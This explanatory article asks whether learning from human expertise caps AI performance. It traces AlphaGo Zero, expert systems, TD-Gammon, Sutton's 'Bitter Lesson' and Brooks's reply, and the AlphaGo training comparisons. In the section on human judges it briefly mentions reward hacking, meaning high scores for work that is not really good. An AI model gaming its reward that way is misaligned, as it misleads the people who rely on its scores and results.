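# Does human expertise limit AI? The argument made after AlphaGo Zero and how it has been tested since 2017

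## The claim made in 2017 and the reasons behind it

The argument that human expertise limits artificial intelligence (AI) is that a system that learns from people picks up their mistakes and blind spots along with their skill. According to this argument, a system can become more capable if it learns from the results of its own actions instead. The argument became widely known in October 2017, when DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games.

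David Silver, who led the research, and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, announced the program on 18 October 2017 in a post titled *AlphaGo Zero*. They wrote that its technique was more powerful than that of earlier versions because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The technical paper in *Nature*, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), was more careful. It said that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even reliable data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner".

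The statements differ in scope as well as caution. The sentence in *Nature* concerns systems that replicate the decisions of experts. DeepMind's earlier Go programs went further, learning first from human games and then by playing against themselves. So the blog post makes a bolder claim, that starting from human games holds a program back even after it has stopped copying. Silver and Hassabis also listed other differences between AlphaGo Zero and its predecessors. For instance, it used no hand-engineered descriptions of the board, and it had one neural network instead of two. They thought these changes helped, but they gave most of the credit to the new learning algorithm.

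Outside researchers were impressed but drew narrower conclusions. Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan wrote in a *Nature* commentary that the results suggested AI could do better by trial and error than by relying on human expertise, but that AlphaGo Zero remained extremely limited in what it knew and could do (Le Roux, 2017, *Self-taught, 'superhuman' AI now even smarter*). Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute told Le Roux that the clever insights behind the program had come from people. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, predicted in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* that the approach would not work for language understanding or robotics, which lack a clear objective function, or formula for scoring how good an outcome is.

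Discussion of the 2017 statements tends to run four claims together:

- The *imitation-ceiling claim*: a system trained only to copy experts cannot go far beyond them.
- The *human-start claim*: a system that starts from human data and then learns by trial and error ends up weaker than one that starts from none.
- The *built-in-knowledge claim*: hand-built expertise helps at first but loses to general methods as computing power grows.
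- The *human-judge claim*: a system that earns its reward through human approval cannot exceed what people can recognise as good.

A person can consistently accept some of these claims and reject others. For example, they might think that pure copying has a ceiling but that an initial period of copying does no lasting harm.

### Basic concepts

Human data means records of what people did or wrote that a system learns from, such as game records, demonstrations or text. Built-in knowledge means whatever designers put into a system by hand, such as the rules of a game, a list of features to look at, the structure of a network or a method of search.

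Imitation learning, a form of supervised learning, trains a system to predict what a person did in the same situation. A Go program, for example, is given a board position and learns to predict the move a strong player chose there. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions without being shown the right one, receives a numerical reward (in Go, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss) and adjusts itself to get more of it. Often the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence, so the system has to work out which of its actions contributed to it. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the system's opponents or partners are copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does.

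Game programs usually learn a policy, which gives the probability of each possible move, and a value, which estimates how well the game will turn out from a given position. Both are useful in tree search, which means exploring possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Go has too many sequences to follow them all, so the policy narrows the search to promising moves, and the value estimate replaces playing each sequence to its end. Search usually finds a better move than the policy would choose alone. A program can therefore train its policy to match the search results, search again with the improved policy, and repeat.

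Exploration means trying actions not yet known to be good, to find better ones. A system that always takes the action it rates highest may never find a better one, but exploring all the time wastes effort on bad moves.

The Elo scale rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between them. A player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about three games in four for a lead of 200 points and ten in eleven for a lead of 400. Researchers often report the results of an ablation as Elo differences. An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to measure what it contributed.

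In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. This is imitation learning, with human writers in place of Go experts, so an argument that began with a board game is also relevant to chatbots.

### Expert systems and the difficulty of extracting knowledge

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers thought human expertise was what computers lacked. Earlier programs had relied on search and logic, which worked for puzzles and simple games but failed on practical problems, where the possibilities multiply with every added factor. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford and others built expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's know-how as if-then rules, such as "if there is an oily sheen on the water, suspect an oil spill" and "if there is no smell of petroleum, reject that idea." A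 "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist and wrote the rules down.

Hayes-Roth's *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems*, a 1984 survey of the American industry, gives rules of thumb for the size of such systems. Expert competence in a narrow area took 500 to 1,000 rules, a whole profession took about 10,000, and "the limits of human expertise" lay at about 100,000. The survey also describes a method for building a system. The engineer makes the program solve training problems as the expert does, asks the expert to review its answers and reasoning, and then changes it to meet the criticism. Because the expert both supplies the rules and judges the results, nothing in the procedure would reveal that the expert was wrong. The survey even advises engineers to avoid problems on which experts disagree. Hayes-Roth found the systems of the day "narrow, shallow and brittle" compared with a human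 specialist and noted that they did not learn from experience.

This looks like a limit, but one that expert systems could sometimes exceed. Hayes-Roth also listed among their common traits the ability to solve very difficult problems as well as human experts or better, and described MACSYMA, a program for manipulating mathematical expressions, as superhuman in its speciality. A machine that applies a person's rules works much faster than the person and does not tire or forget a case.

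Silver and colleagues cited a single work for their remark about a ceiling, *Building Expert Systems* (1983), edited by Hayes-Roth, Waterman and Lenat. The book covers how to design, build and evaluate expert systems, which use rules that engineers write by hand, and the software for making them. A neural network that learns from many thousands of expert games is a different kind of system, so further argument is needed to show that a limit on hand-written rules also applies to it.

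The same literature better supports the practical complaint about the cost and availability of human knowledge. Feigenbaum's work of 1977 became the standard reference for the "knowledge bottleneck", the difficulties engineers meet when they try to get knowledge out of experts and into a program. DENDRAL, a Stanford system that worked out the structure of molecules, took 15 years to develop. *Learning Linear Causal Models* adds that some fields have no human experts to interview. Silver and Hassabis put this practical reason first in their post, writing that human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". The reason does not depend on any of the four claims, because a method that works without human data would be useful where none exists, even if such data did not limit a system's final strength.

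The expert systems industry faded. In 1985, revenue from expert systems was projected to grow elevenfold by 1990. Looking back in 2000, Gaines found in *Knowledge Science and Technology* that the projected growth of the AI industry had apparently not happened and that most of the companies once listed as selling the tools no longer existed. Part of the technology survived inside ordinary business software, where people no longer thought of it as AI. Some systems did what their builders had promised. At a fermentation plant of the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert system took over the checking of fermentors from an employee called Phil and saved him 40 hours a month. Phil was satisfied once the program reliably reached the same conclusions he would have reached from the same data. This was a success for Eli Lilly, but a program held to that standard could not reach better conclusions than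 Phil's.

### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, made an early comparison in backgammon between learning from experts and learning from experience. He began with experts, training a neural network to pick which of two alternatives an expert preferred (Tesauro, 1988, *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*). His program Neurogammon, which learned from collections of expert play, won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad in London. According to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989), no learning program had won a tournament before.

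TD-Gammon, its successor, learned by self-play. The program looks at each position it could reach with the current dice roll, estimates the expected outcome and moves to the best one, for both sides. Its estimates improve by a method called temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction moves towards the one that follows it. If Yₜ is the network's estimate at step t and w stands for its adjustable weights, the change after each step is

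wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where k runs from 1 to t. The bracket is the surprise, the amount by which the estimate has just risen or fallen. The sum spreads the correction back over earlier positions, with less weight on the more distant ones when λ is below 1, and α sets the size of the step. At the end of the game the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. The human contribution to this procedure is the rules of backgammon and the design of the network.

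In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reported results for two versions of the self-taught network. One received as input only the number of checkers at each location on the board. The other also received Neurogammon's hand-made features, which encoded concepts that experts consider important.

| Program | Learned from | Input | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon | expert play | board and hand-made features | strong intermediate |
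| Self-play network | its own games | board only | about equal to Neurogammon |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 and later | its own games | board and hand-made features | far above Neurogammon |

TD-Gammon used the same features as Neurogammon but learned from self-play instead of human examples, and it was much stronger. This is evidence for the imitation-ceiling claim, though the comparison was not perfectly controlled, since later versions of TD-Gammon also looked ahead before moving. Comparing the two self-taught networks, however, suggests that human knowledge helped. After 200,000 games, the version without human concepts had only drawn level with Neurogammon, and adding hand-built knowledge lifted self-play well past it. Tesauro did not test the human-start claim. His article lists training on recorded expert games as an idea for future work, along with a scheme that alternates short lessons from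 experts with longer periods of self-play.

Against people, TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991, 7 points over 38 games in 1992 and one point over 40 games in its latest test. By then some experts had begun to learn from it. For 30 years nearly all of them had answered certain opening rolls with slotting, a risky move. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers. A few leading players tried this and won tournaments, and slotting almost disappeared. Twenty-two years before AlphaGo Zero, Tesauro reached much the same conclusion as Silver and Hassabis. He wrote that doing without human teachers was also "liberating", because the program escaped human biases that might be wrong.

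Tesauro was cautious about extending the result to other games. In backgammon, the dice make a program explore by putting it in positions it would not have chosen. He warned that in a game without chance, self-play might cover only a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. He expected programs for these games to need another source of randomness, and DeepMind later added random noise to AlphaGo Zero's choice of moves during training.

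### Copying an expert and seeking a reward

The reasoning behind the imitation-ceiling claim is easiest to see in the quantities that the two methods optimise. Write s for the situation, a for an action, and p(a | s) for the probability that the system gives to that action. Imitation learning goes through the records of expert play and minimises the average of

−log p(expert's action | s).

This penalty is zero when the system is certain of the action that the expert took, and it grows without bound as the probability of that action falls towards zero. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

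Σₐ p(a | s) Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the average reward that follows from taking action a. The expert appears nowhere in the second formula, and winning appears nowhere in the first.

Suppose a position offers three moves. Experts play A 70% of the time and B 30%, and nobody ever plays C. Move A wins 50% of games, B wins 45% and C wins 60%. The best possible imitator plays A and B in the experts' proportions and wins 48.5%. If it moved a tenth of its probability to C, it would win more often, but its average penalty would rise from 0.61 to 0.72. If it always played C, its penalty would be infinite. Under reinforcement learning, always playing C is the best policy. An imitation objective therefore penalizes a stronger move that no expert plays, and more data from the same experts does not help.

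The example also shows how an imitator can outperform the experts it learned from. If it always picks its most probable move, it will play A every time and win 50%, slightly more than the experts, because it drops their occasional inferior choice. With a large and varied group of experts, the gain may be considerable, because each contributes good habits and their individual mistakes average out. Adding tree search to a copied policy can improve it further, but such a system no longer only copies. The defensible claim is therefore that imitation does not take a system *far* beyond its teachers. Refuting it would require a system trained only to predict what experts do, with no reward and no search. That system would have to beat the best of those experts, not just the average one, by a wide margin on a measure that does not depend on their opinion.

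What the human-start claim adds is a reason why the damage might last. Reinforcement learning gets information only about actions that the system tries. In its simplest form, with a policy that turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, the push towards an action is on average

p(a | s) × (Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where V(s) is the value, the average result under the present policy. Take a system that has copied the experts and gives C a probability of one in a thousand. Its push towards C is about 0.0001. In a system that starts with all three moves equally likely the push is 0.028, some 240 times as strong. The copier would get there in the end if training went on long enough and nothing else interfered, but in practice training stops, and meanwhile the system is building the rest of its play around A.

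An example with only three moves favours the claim, however. A Go board has 361 points, and a game can last for hundreds of moves. In many other tasks, a beginner acting at random would never reach a reward and so would have nothing to learn from. Human data then has the opposite effect, because it leads the learner to where rewards can be found. Designers can also add noise or use a wide search to make a system that copies humans explore. Whether human data helps more than it limits depends on the task and on how much exploration the designers provide, so only experiments can settle the question. The right experiment compares two systems with the same network, features, search method and computing budget, one starting from human data and the other from random weights, and runs both until they stop improving. If the system that started from human data finishes level or ahead, the claim is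 false for that task. An early lead for that system doesn't refute the claim, because the claim's supporters expect one.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and Brooks's reply

The best-known statement of the built-in-knowledge claim is *The Bitter Lesson*, a March 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and the originator of the temporal-difference methods that Tesauro used. Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation work better by a large margin. He described a recurring pattern in which researchers build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

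His explanation is largely economic. The price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan a project as though the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, using human knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. Over a period slightly longer than the project, far more computation becomes available. By then, a program full of special cases is poorly suited to use it, and its makers have spent their time on those cases and grown attached to them.

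Sutton's leading example is chess. The methods that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Sutton remembered them as "not good losers". Gaines reflected some of that attitude in a review three years after the match, when he wrote that the search strategy of Deep Blue, the winning machine, "was not an AI or ES approach" (ES stands for expert systems). In Sutton's account, Go followed the same course 20 years later, with self-play learning added to search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods defeated programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks later took the trend further. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

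Silver drew a different lesson from Go. He told reporters in 2017 that people assume machine learning is all about big data and massive computation, but that AlphaGo Zero showed "algorithms matter much more". The two views can be reconciled, since Sutton also wanted better algorithms, as long as they were general. He objected to knowledge that designers put in by hand, so "The Bitter Lesson" is neither an argument against human data nor a theory of AlphaGo Zero. Modern speech recognition, one of the successes he cites, depends on learning from huge sets of recorded human speech. A language model that learns from billions of human sentences with few built-in rules of grammar also fits his lesson well enough, but the imitation-ceiling claim still applies to it.

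The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argued that AI still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard tool for labelling images. Its designers built in the fact that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton had conceded in passing that vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, but Brooks thought they needed more such built-in knowledge. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. The network had no built-in way to recover an object's true colour from the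 colour of the pixels. Larger training sets might fix this, but people must assemble and label them, and Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to ignore that work. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) attributes to both Brooks and the computer scientist Shimon Whiteson the view that all of Sutton's supposedly knowledge-free examples were products of substantial human ingenuity.

Brooks also objected to the cost of computation. Some chip designers reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. He wanted researchers to count "the total cost of any solution", including human effort and energy. The large companies went on to pay for far bigger networks than those he thought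 unsustainable, so this part of his reply has held up less well as a forecast. His point about hidden human work does not depend on prices and is harder to answer.

People disagree partly over what counts as knowledge. Sutton would let designers build in methods for discovering things but not the discoveries, and a convolutional layer has elements of both. One reader of Brooks's post suggested a more useful test, that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. The fact that Go's rules stay the same when the board is rotated passes this test, but a rule against a type of move that experts dislike may fail it by ruling out good moves.

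Researchers could settle the rest by measuring how much hand-built components help at more than one scale of computing. Sutton said such a component would always help at the current level of computing, so showing that one does is no objection to him. Evidence against the built-in-knowledge claim would be a component whose benefit, measured by ablation, holds steady or grows while computing power increases many times over. Because the claim is about "the long run" and gives no date, supporters can always reply that the decisive increase is still to come. A fair test therefore has to measure the trend. If the benefit shrinks with each increase in computing, Sutton is probably right about that component even before the benefit reaches zero.

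### When people are the judges

All of this assumes that the reward is sound. The rules of Go and backgammon determine who has won, but most tasks have no such rule. Etzioni raised this objection in 2017, and it remains. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), companies that want to train AI agents on office work must first define a good result in a way that resists reward hacking (high scores for work that is not really good), and must then still measure the many interactions that produce the result. A common workaround is to have people rate or compare the system's outputs and to use their approval as the reward.

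According to the human-judge claim, human expertise again limits a system when people judge its actions. The system no longer copies what people do and may well find things that no person would have produced, but it can learn to prefer an action only if the judges prefer it. Silver and Sutton made this argument in their 2025 essay "The Era of Experience".

An example in Tesauro's article shows how human judgment could mislead training, though he used it for another purpose. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made the obvious play, which three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended a play that traditional thinking would reject. Tesauro compared the two using rollouts, in which the program plays each position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls. TD-Gammon's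 choice came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point per game, a large margin at that level. If the commentators' approval had been the reward, training would have pushed the program away from the better move.

Yet most experts accepted the verdict once they had seen the rollouts. What people can recognise as good depends on the evidence they have and how long they can study it, and it usually extends well beyond what they could have produced themselves. Readers can follow proofs they would never have found, for example. So the claim sets a higher limit than the imitation-ceiling claim does, and that limit can move. The claim would fail if a system rewarded only by human approval reliably performed at a level that its judges could not tell from a worse one when they rated it, and if an independent check, such as a rollout, an experiment or a formal proof, later confirmed the difference. Success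 in a task where the judges could already see who had won would not test the claim.

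## AlphaGo Zero: Go learned without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has no dice, so Tesauro would have expected self-play to work poorly, and for years it did. The programs NeuroGo and RLGO learned from their own games by temporal-difference methods but never played better than a weak amateur. Programs that combined tree search with hand-written rules of thumb reached strong amateur level, as Silver and colleagues recounted.

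DeepMind's first successful Go programs started from human games. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had two neural networks. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through reinforcement learning. Its value network learned from self-play games to predict the winner. AlphaGo Lee, a larger program of similar design, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals around the turn of 2017, and in May it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. All three programs also used hand-made features as input and judged positions partly by rollouts, which are fast, rough games played out to the end. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the hand-made features and the rollouts.

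| Version | Start of training | Hand-made features and rollouts | Chips used in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | human games | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | human games | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | random weights | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. The ratings come from an internal DeepMind tournament in which each program had five seconds per move.

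### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position, the network outputs a set of move probabilities p, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats these steps:

1. *Search.* Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in all. A simulation follows moves through the tree of continuations explored so far until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move on the path. The share of simulations that went through each available move gives an improved set of probabilities, π.
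2. *Self-play.* The program chooses a move according to π, then does the same for the other side, and so on until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 for positions in which the player to move went on to win and −1 for the rest.
3. *Training.* The program samples positions from its latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
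4. *Checking.* The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of training games.

The search is where better moves come from. At each position in a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest score on

Q + k p √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, n is how many there have been, N is the total for all moves in that position, and k sets the amount of exploration. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks as a move accumulates visits, so in the end the results count for more than the network's first impression.

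In the previous section's example, moves A and C win 50% and 60% of games, which correspond to values of 0 and 0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1. Suppose the network wrongly gives A a probability of 0.9 and C only 0.1, but evaluates the resulting positions correctly. With k set to 1, the search will spend about 177 of its 1,600 simulations on A and 1,423 on C. This raises the probability of the better move from 0.10 to 0.89, and the network then learns to produce that figure without searching.

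The quantity that training minimises is

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The last keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. The middle term is the imitation penalty from the previous section, with the search's probabilities in place of the expert's move. AlphaGo Zero is thus an imitator as well. However, its teacher is its own search, which uses the network and gets stronger whenever the network does.

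Each round can improve on the last because the network learns from two kinds of outside information, neither of which requires a strong player. The first is the consequences of moves, which the search explores. A capture that is hard to foresee is easy to recognise once it is on the board, so evaluating a position several moves ahead is often more accurate than evaluating the current one, and the search averages hundreds of these evaluations. The second is the result of the game, which depends only on the rules. If the network overrates a type of position, the program will lose from such positions more often than v predicts, and training will lower the estimate. Values become reliable first near the end of the game, where little can still change, and then in earlier positions over many rounds.

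This reasoning does not guarantee that the network will improve. A neural network only approximates the search results, and correcting it in one kind of position can introduce errors in another. The checking step limits the damage by rejecting networks that have not clearly improved. Self-play may also settle into a narrow range of moves, a danger Tesauro described. In the example above, suppose the network gives C a probability of only 0.001, and A wins 55% of games, a value of 0.1. An untried move starts with an average of 0, and even after 1,600 simulations the exploration term for C is only 0.001 × 40 = 0.04. Since C's total stays below A's value, the search never tries C, and the network is not trained to prefer it even though it is the better move.

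To prevent this, the program mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current move, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. Most of the noise falls on a few moves, which vary each time, so over millions of games the program seriously tries even unlikely moves. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it also picks its move at random in proportion to π instead of always choosing the most probable one. Silver and colleagues found that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had suggested.

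### Results

DeepMind's first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. The network had 20 residual blocks, each a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The shortcuts make very deep networks easier to train. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match against Lee Sedol, with two hours of thinking time for each program.

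In a second run, a network with 40 blocks started again from random weights and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. This version reached 5,185 Elo, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master. The formula in the previous section converts the gap of 327 points into an expected score:

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.152) ≈ 0.87

The ratings therefore predict that AlphaGo Zero would win about 87 of 100 games. When the two programs played 100 games with two hours each, it won 89–11. The agreement is reassuring because the ratings came from much faster games, at five seconds per move.

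The tournament also included a player that used AlphaGo Zero's network without any search and chose the move with the highest p. Its rating was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. Search during play added 2,130 points to the finished program's rating.

Silver and Hassabis stressed how little hardware AlphaGo Zero needed, but their figure of four TPUs is for playing, and training took far more. At 0.4 seconds per move and perhaps 200 moves per game, the 4.9 million games of the short run would have taken one machine about 12 years, so about 1,500 machines must have been generating games in parallel. The true number is not public. The University of Alberta's *what we don't know*, a set of course notes on game-tree search, lists the training hardware first among the details DeepMind left out. A person who played ten games a day would need nearly 8,000 years to play the 29 million games of the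 longer run.

### What the program learned

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily trying to capture stones. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death (whether a group of stones can avoid capture) and of influence and territory. A game it played against itself at 70 hours involved several simultaneous battles and was decided by half a point.

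Silver and colleagues tracked the program's use of joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that human players have worked out over centuries. It discovered five common ones during the three-day run. At 10 hours it favoured a weak corner sequence, and at 47 hours it favoured the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals. Later it came to favour a variation of that invasion that people had not known.

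AlphaGo Zero arrived at many of the same moves as people without access to human games. Much of what people believed about Go was therefore sound, and a program that copied human play would have learned mostly good habits. AlphaGo Zero also found new variations in the corners, the most heavily studied part of the board, which is evidence that the human record was incomplete even there.

AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders surprisingly late in its training, although human beginners learn about them in their first lessons. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and each move forces the reply. The outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side. AlphaGo Zero probably learned this late because a ladder can run for dozens of moves. A person learns the pattern as a rule and follows it to the end, while a search that spreads its simulations over many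 moves seldom looks that far along a single line. Earlier versions had less trouble with ladders. According to a contributor to the *Leela Zero progress thread*, a forum discussion of an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, Master's input included two hand-made layers that marked ladder captures and escapes. Human knowledge would therefore have saved AlphaGo Zero time, though it learned ladders without it.

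### The comparison with a network trained on human games

The best-controlled evidence in the AlphaGo Zero paper comes from a second 20-block network, which DeepMind trained to predict human moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. It had the same architecture as the self-taught network and also trained for three days. DeepMind then tested both networks on a separate collection of professional games.

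The human-trained network correctly predicted professionals' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But when both played using the same kind of search, the self-taught program overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues inferred that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy fundamentally different from human play.

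The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the network trained on human games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. The article's main text describes the human-trained network as more accurate, but the figures in its tables show the reverse.

This supports the imitation-ceiling claim more strongly than it may appear to, because the human-trained player also used tree search and so did more than imitate. A shortage of human games does not seem to have been the main problem. The human-trained network predicted 62.0% of moves in the KGS games it had trained on and 60.4% in KGS games it had not seen. Because this difference is so small, more games by the same players would probably not have helped much.

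The comparison has two limitations. The KGS games were played by good amateurs, and training on professional games might have produced a stronger imitator. When training the network on human games, DeepMind also gave the prediction of winners only a hundredth of its usual weight, to keep the network from memorising results. The search relies on those predictions, so some of the difference in strength may come from poorly trained predictions rather than from copying human moves. The experiment shows that this way of learning from people fell well short of self-play, but not how strong a network trained on human games could become.

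### The matches against AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is its best-known result, but it is weak evidence about the effect of human data because AlphaGo Lee also used an older kind of network. To measure how much the network design mattered, DeepMind trained four networks on the same two million self-play games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero and had each play using AlphaGo Zero's search. The designs used either residual blocks or AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers, and either combined policy and value in one network or kept them separate. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo. Combining policy and value added about 600 more, partly because it saved computation but mainly, the researchers thought, because learning both tasks gave the network a more generally useful representation of the board.

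A player with a 1,200-point Elo lead is expected to win 999 of 1,000 games. The new architecture alone could therefore have produced a score close to 100–0, even if both programs had learned from the same games. This estimate is rough because DeepMind measured the architecture's gains with AlphaGo Zero's data and search, and they might have been smaller in the older program.

AlphaGo Master is a closer match to AlphaGo Zero because it used the same architecture, learning algorithm and search method. But its training began with human games, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and rollouts. Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was 327 points stronger than Master. So more than three quarters of the improvement from Lee to Zero came before the human games were removed.

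Master's start from human games could explain the remaining 327 points, but so could several other differences. Its hand-made features may have interfered with its network's learning, or its rollouts may have produced misleading evaluations. The two programs may also have differed in network size and training time. For this match, AlphaGo Zero used a 40-block network trained for 40 days, but Silver and colleagues gave neither figure for Master, and "the same architecture" could describe a network of 20 blocks or of 40. If Master's network was smaller or trained for less time, that alone could account for much of the gap. The features may instead have helped Master, in which case the human start may have lowered its rating by more than 327 points.

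Reports from May 2017, when Master played Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, add some detail but do not settle the matter. Google (2017) announced that the new version used a tenth of the computing power of the previous year's and learned much more quickly. Andy Okun, who covered the event for American Go players, reported a talk in which Silver said that both of Master's networks had trained on self-play games by earlier versions of AlphaGo, because these had become the best data available. Human games had therefore shaped Master's initial weights and the play of its predecessors, but their influence was indirect by the end of training. Any lasting harm from starting with human games would have had to survive a great deal of self-play.

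A commenter in the AGA E-Journal (2017), the newsletter of the American Go Association, complained that Master repeated the same opening in all its published games against AlphaGo Zero. In the 60 online games against professionals, Master had varied its opening, playing its first stone on a different kind of corner point in about a quarter of its games as Black. The commenter wondered whether this was really the same program and thought the games would have been much more valuable if Master had been free to vary its moves. Games that begin the same way are not independent tests, so the 89–11 score overstates AlphaGo Zero's advantage if the opening happened to suit it.

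DeepMind could have run the controlled test of the human-start claim described in the previous section. Its network trained on KGS games had the same 20 blocks and the same input as the self-taught one, so researchers could have continued training it by self-play and compared the two. Silver and colleagues reported no such run. They concluded that pure reinforcement learning reached a much higher final level than "training on human expert data" and needed only a few more hours. This is a fair comparison with copying alone, but the 2017 Go results don't settle whether the human-start claim is true. The results do show that the copying stage was unnecessary, and that skipping it added less than a day of training on DeepMind's hardware.

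### Marcus's objection and the four items of knowledge

The *Nature* paper had the phrase "without human knowledge" in its title, and its abstract described learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected that AlphaGo Zero was far from a blank slate. He treats the abilities of any person or machine as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules of Go, a representation of the board, a procedure for exploiting the board's symmetries, convolutional layers, and a tree search that programmers had refined over a decade of work on computer Go. Many of the people who built it knew the game well. Fan Hui, the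 European champion whom the first AlphaGo defeated, co-wrote the paper.

Silver and colleagues had in fact published their own list of the knowledge about Go that the program used:

- the rules, which the search needs to work out the position after each move, to know which moves are legal and to score finished games;
- a particular scoring system, Tromp-Taylor, which gives a definite result even when the players stop before the boundaries are settled;
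- the arrangement of the input as a 19 × 19 image, with a network to match;
- the fact that the rules stay the same if one rotates or reflects the board, or swaps the colours (apart from the points White receives for moving second).

Silver and colleagues left out even a piece of advice that all earlier programs had used, not to fill in one's own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. The main difference between their list of what was built into the program and Marcus's is that his includes tree search, because he counted everything the system did not learn. Silver and colleagues counted only what someone would have to replace to apply the program to another game of the same type, and tree search would carry over unchanged.

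Marcus supported his broader count by comparing AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which was closer to a blank slate. That system was given the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules, symmetries or tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go, failed and not reported the result. He had no evidence for this, but his argument depends only on the weaker assumption that such a system would not have played Go at the top level. If so, some of AlphaGo Zero's success came from its additional structure. The 2,130-point gap between the network with and without search is consistent with this. The gap understates the role of search, because search also supplied the network's training targets.

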